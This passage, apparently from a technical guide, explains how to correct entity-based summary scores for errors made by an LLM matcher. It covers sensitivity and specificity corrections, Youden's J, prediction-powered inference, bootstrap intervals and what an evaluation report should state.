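Corrected score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

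With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the observed recalls of 0.875 and 0.65 from the earlier example become:

- System A: (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.675/0.75 = 0.90
- System B: (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45/0.75 = 0.60

These are the true recalls, but only because the error rates are exactly right. The next table shows the result if the team's specificity estimate is at either end of the intervals for 50 and 250 labels.

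| Specificity used | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 (correct) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |

System B's score changes much more than system A's because more of its reference entities are absent, and specificity affects only absent entities. The systems' ranking stays the same because both receive the same correction.

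An honest interval has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. Let p be the observed score from n entities and θ the corrected score. Let q₀ be the specificity, measured on m₀ absent entities, and q₁ the sensitivity, measured on m₁ present ones. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Suppose system B's observed recall of 0.65 comes from 1,000 entities, and people labelled another 125, 50 as absent and 75 as present. The variance is (0.00023 + 0.00051 + 0.00023)/0.5625, or about 0.0017, so the corrected recall is 0.60 ± 0.08. (This calculation omits a minor adjustment that Lee and colleagues make for small samples.) Ignoring matcher errors would give a narrower interval, 0.65 ± 0.03, that excludes the true value.

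The team could also ignore the matcher and calculate recall directly from the 125 human labels, which gives 0.60 ± 0.09. This is almost as precise as the corrected score, so scoring another 1,000 entities with a mediocre matcher adds very little precision.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 0.85, even with unlimited automatic scores. At 0.90, the correction is more precise for true scores between 0.17 and 0.83, and at 0.95 this range widens to between 0.06 and 0.94. A very good summarizer may therefore need an even better matcher to make the correction worthwhile. None of the seven judges they tested on people's choices between chatbot answers was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set of answers, the much smaller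 GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

In their simulations, 95% intervals for the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals also worked on real chatbot comparisons, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

Dividing the human labels well can make the interval narrower. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten cases of each kind, then choosing the ratio of absent to present cases with this rule:

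m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

With 300 labels, the best division is about 67 absent and 233 present entities for system A, and about 156 absent and 144 present for system B. A random sample of 300 of system A's reference entities would contain only about 30 absent ones, so the team would have to look for more absent entities.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect matcher and 0 for one that accepts absent entities as often as present ones. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies any error in the observed score or the error rates. An error of 3 points in the observed score becomes 4 points when J is 0.75 and 30 points when J is 0.1.

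Lee and colleagues show that, in theory, a team can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system, even if one system is much better than another, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across systems. Fiedler tested the correction with weak judges and with error rates that differ between systems, and found that sensitivity and specificity often change from one system to another.

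In the earlier example with biology questions, Mistral Large was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 points.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

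Without a correction, the wrong model scores higher. Correcting both systems with shared error rates increases the error from 17.5 points to 37.8, and the interval still excludes the true lead. Using separate error rates for each system removes the false confidence but makes the interval too wide to be useful. This happens when J is close to zero for one of the systems.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, as it did in biology, the systems shouldn't share error rates. But an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval included zero and the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the confidence interval for that gap excluded zero.

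A small validation sample adds to the problem by making J uncertain, and it may be too small to reveal a difference between systems. When J is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable answer. Evaluators could also improve the matcher and test it again on new labels, which may be cheaper than collecting enough labels to correct for a bad one.

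### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, combines a few human scores with many automatic ones and doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. Suppose people calculate recall for 40 randomly chosen summaries and get an average of 0.70. The automatic score averages 0.76 on those 40 and 0.80 on 400 others. The other summaries seem to be slightly better, so the estimate should be higher than 0.70:

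Estimate = human average + λ × (automatic average on the 400 − automatic average on the 40)

With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.70 + (0.80 − 0.76), or 0.74. A version called PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the automatic score is unrelated to the human one, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is just the human average. A bad metric therefore does little harm to this estimate, but it can make a correction that divides by J useless.

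Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, calculate how much human work this saves. When there are many more automatic scores than human ones, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, and 0.7 saves 49%. For a comparison of two systems, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their automatic scores on each input. A high system-level correlation, like many of those in published tests of summary metrics, doesn't guarantee any saving.

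Gao and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on machine translation, with 20 to 200 human-scored inputs and 800 others. For one metric, GEMBA, 95% intervals calculated from the automatic scores alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. With prediction-powered inference, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from the human scores alone. Scoring the two systems on different inputs instead of the same ones raised the variance by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

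They also found that the usual significance test can report too many false differences when there are few human labels. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, was more reliable. The study did not involve scoring summaries, so these savings may not carry over.

Martinon and colleagues had less success in practice. For each of three subjects, they collected about 30 human labels on whether answers were relevant. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, but it agreed with people little more often than chance. Combining the human and GPT-4o labels gave the precision of 32 human labels instead of 29 in finance, and added almost nothing in the other two subjects. In a simulation with 140 human labels, the model had to agree with people 93% of the time to match the precision of 375 labels. Martinon and colleagues note that writing a prompt that reaches this level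 of agreement could take longer than labelling more answers.

PPI++ was also the most reliable method in Fiedler's biology test, where it correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated a lead of 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, just below its interval of 5.9 to 23.7. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found in simulations that PPI++ was more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, especially with weak judges.

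Its main disadvantage is that each new system needs its own human labels, which should come from a random sample of that system's summaries. If people label only the difficult summaries, the estimate can be biased even when the judge's error rates are the same on easy and difficult ones.

### Corrections specific to entity scores

Precision and recall need separate corrections because the matcher's error rates may differ between the two directions. For example, a long source gives the matcher more chances to find a false match than a short summary does. The formula doesn't apply to F1, which isn't a simple share of accepted entities, so the team should correct precision and recall first and then combine them. A corrected precision of 0.90 and a corrected recall of 0.60 give an F1 of 0.72.

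The interval formulas assume that entities are independent, but entities in the same summary tend to share errors. If a summary uses unusual abbreviations, for example, the matcher may reject several of its entities. With k entities per summary and a correlation of r between their errors, the variance increases by a factor of about 1 + (k − 1)r. For 20 entities per summary and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 1,000 entities give only about as much precision as 345 independent ones. System B's margin of error would grow from 0.08 to about 0.14.

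A bootstrap can include this effect without a formula:

1. Draw whole summaries at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Do the same for the validation sample, which the team labelled.
3. Recalculate the sensitivity, specificity and corrected score.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the corrected scores as the interval.

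When comparing two systems, the team should sample patients rather than individual summaries and keep both systems' summaries for each patient. For the validation sample, labeling a few entities in many summaries is usually better than labeling every entity in a few. At 20 entities per summary, 125 labels would cover only about six summaries, too few to represent a system's usual output.

Even a perfect correction for matcher errors doesn't account for reference entities that the extractor missed, because the matcher never checks for them. But the team can calculate the range that true recall must fall in. Suppose the extractor finds 80% of the reference entities, and corrected recall on those is 0.90. True recall is then between 0.72 (0.80 × 0.90), if the summary omits all the missed entities, and 0.92 (0.72 + 0.20), if it includes them all. The team can narrow this range by improving the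 extractor, but not by collecting more labels for the matcher.

Prediction-powered inference can adjust for entities the extractor missed if people make their own lists from the texts. Recall computed from those lists accounts for the missed entities, and the estimate moves toward it. If people only check the extractor's list, they leave out the same entities.

Entities can also disappear before the extractor runs. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used a language model to collect results from papers on how well LLM judges agree with human raters, and compared it with people who read the same papers. The people found an average of 13.9 results per paper and the model found 4.3. Most of the missing results were in tables that the software lost when converting the PDFs to text. A team that gives its labellers the converted text instead of the original document wouldn't notice this loss.

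### What to report

A report of an entity score should contain enough detail for another team to repeat the calculation and judge the size of the errors. It should state:

- the full extraction and matching prompts, including the worked examples
- the exact model version, the settings and the date of the run
- the entity guidelines, with the rules for partial matches, duplicates and empty lists
- whether the score pools entities or averages summaries, and whether it compares the summary with the source or a reference
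- how many outputs the program couldn't read, and what it did with them
- how the team chose the validation sample, how many summaries and entities it contains, who labelled it, and how well they agreed
- the extractor's precision and recall, and the matcher's sensitivity and specificity in each direction, for each system and with intervals
- the results of the planted-error tests, repeated runs and reworded prompts
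- the agreement with human ratings of single summaries
- the observed and corrected scores, the correction method, and whether the systems shared error rates
- an interval for each corrected score, and which sources of uncertainty it includes
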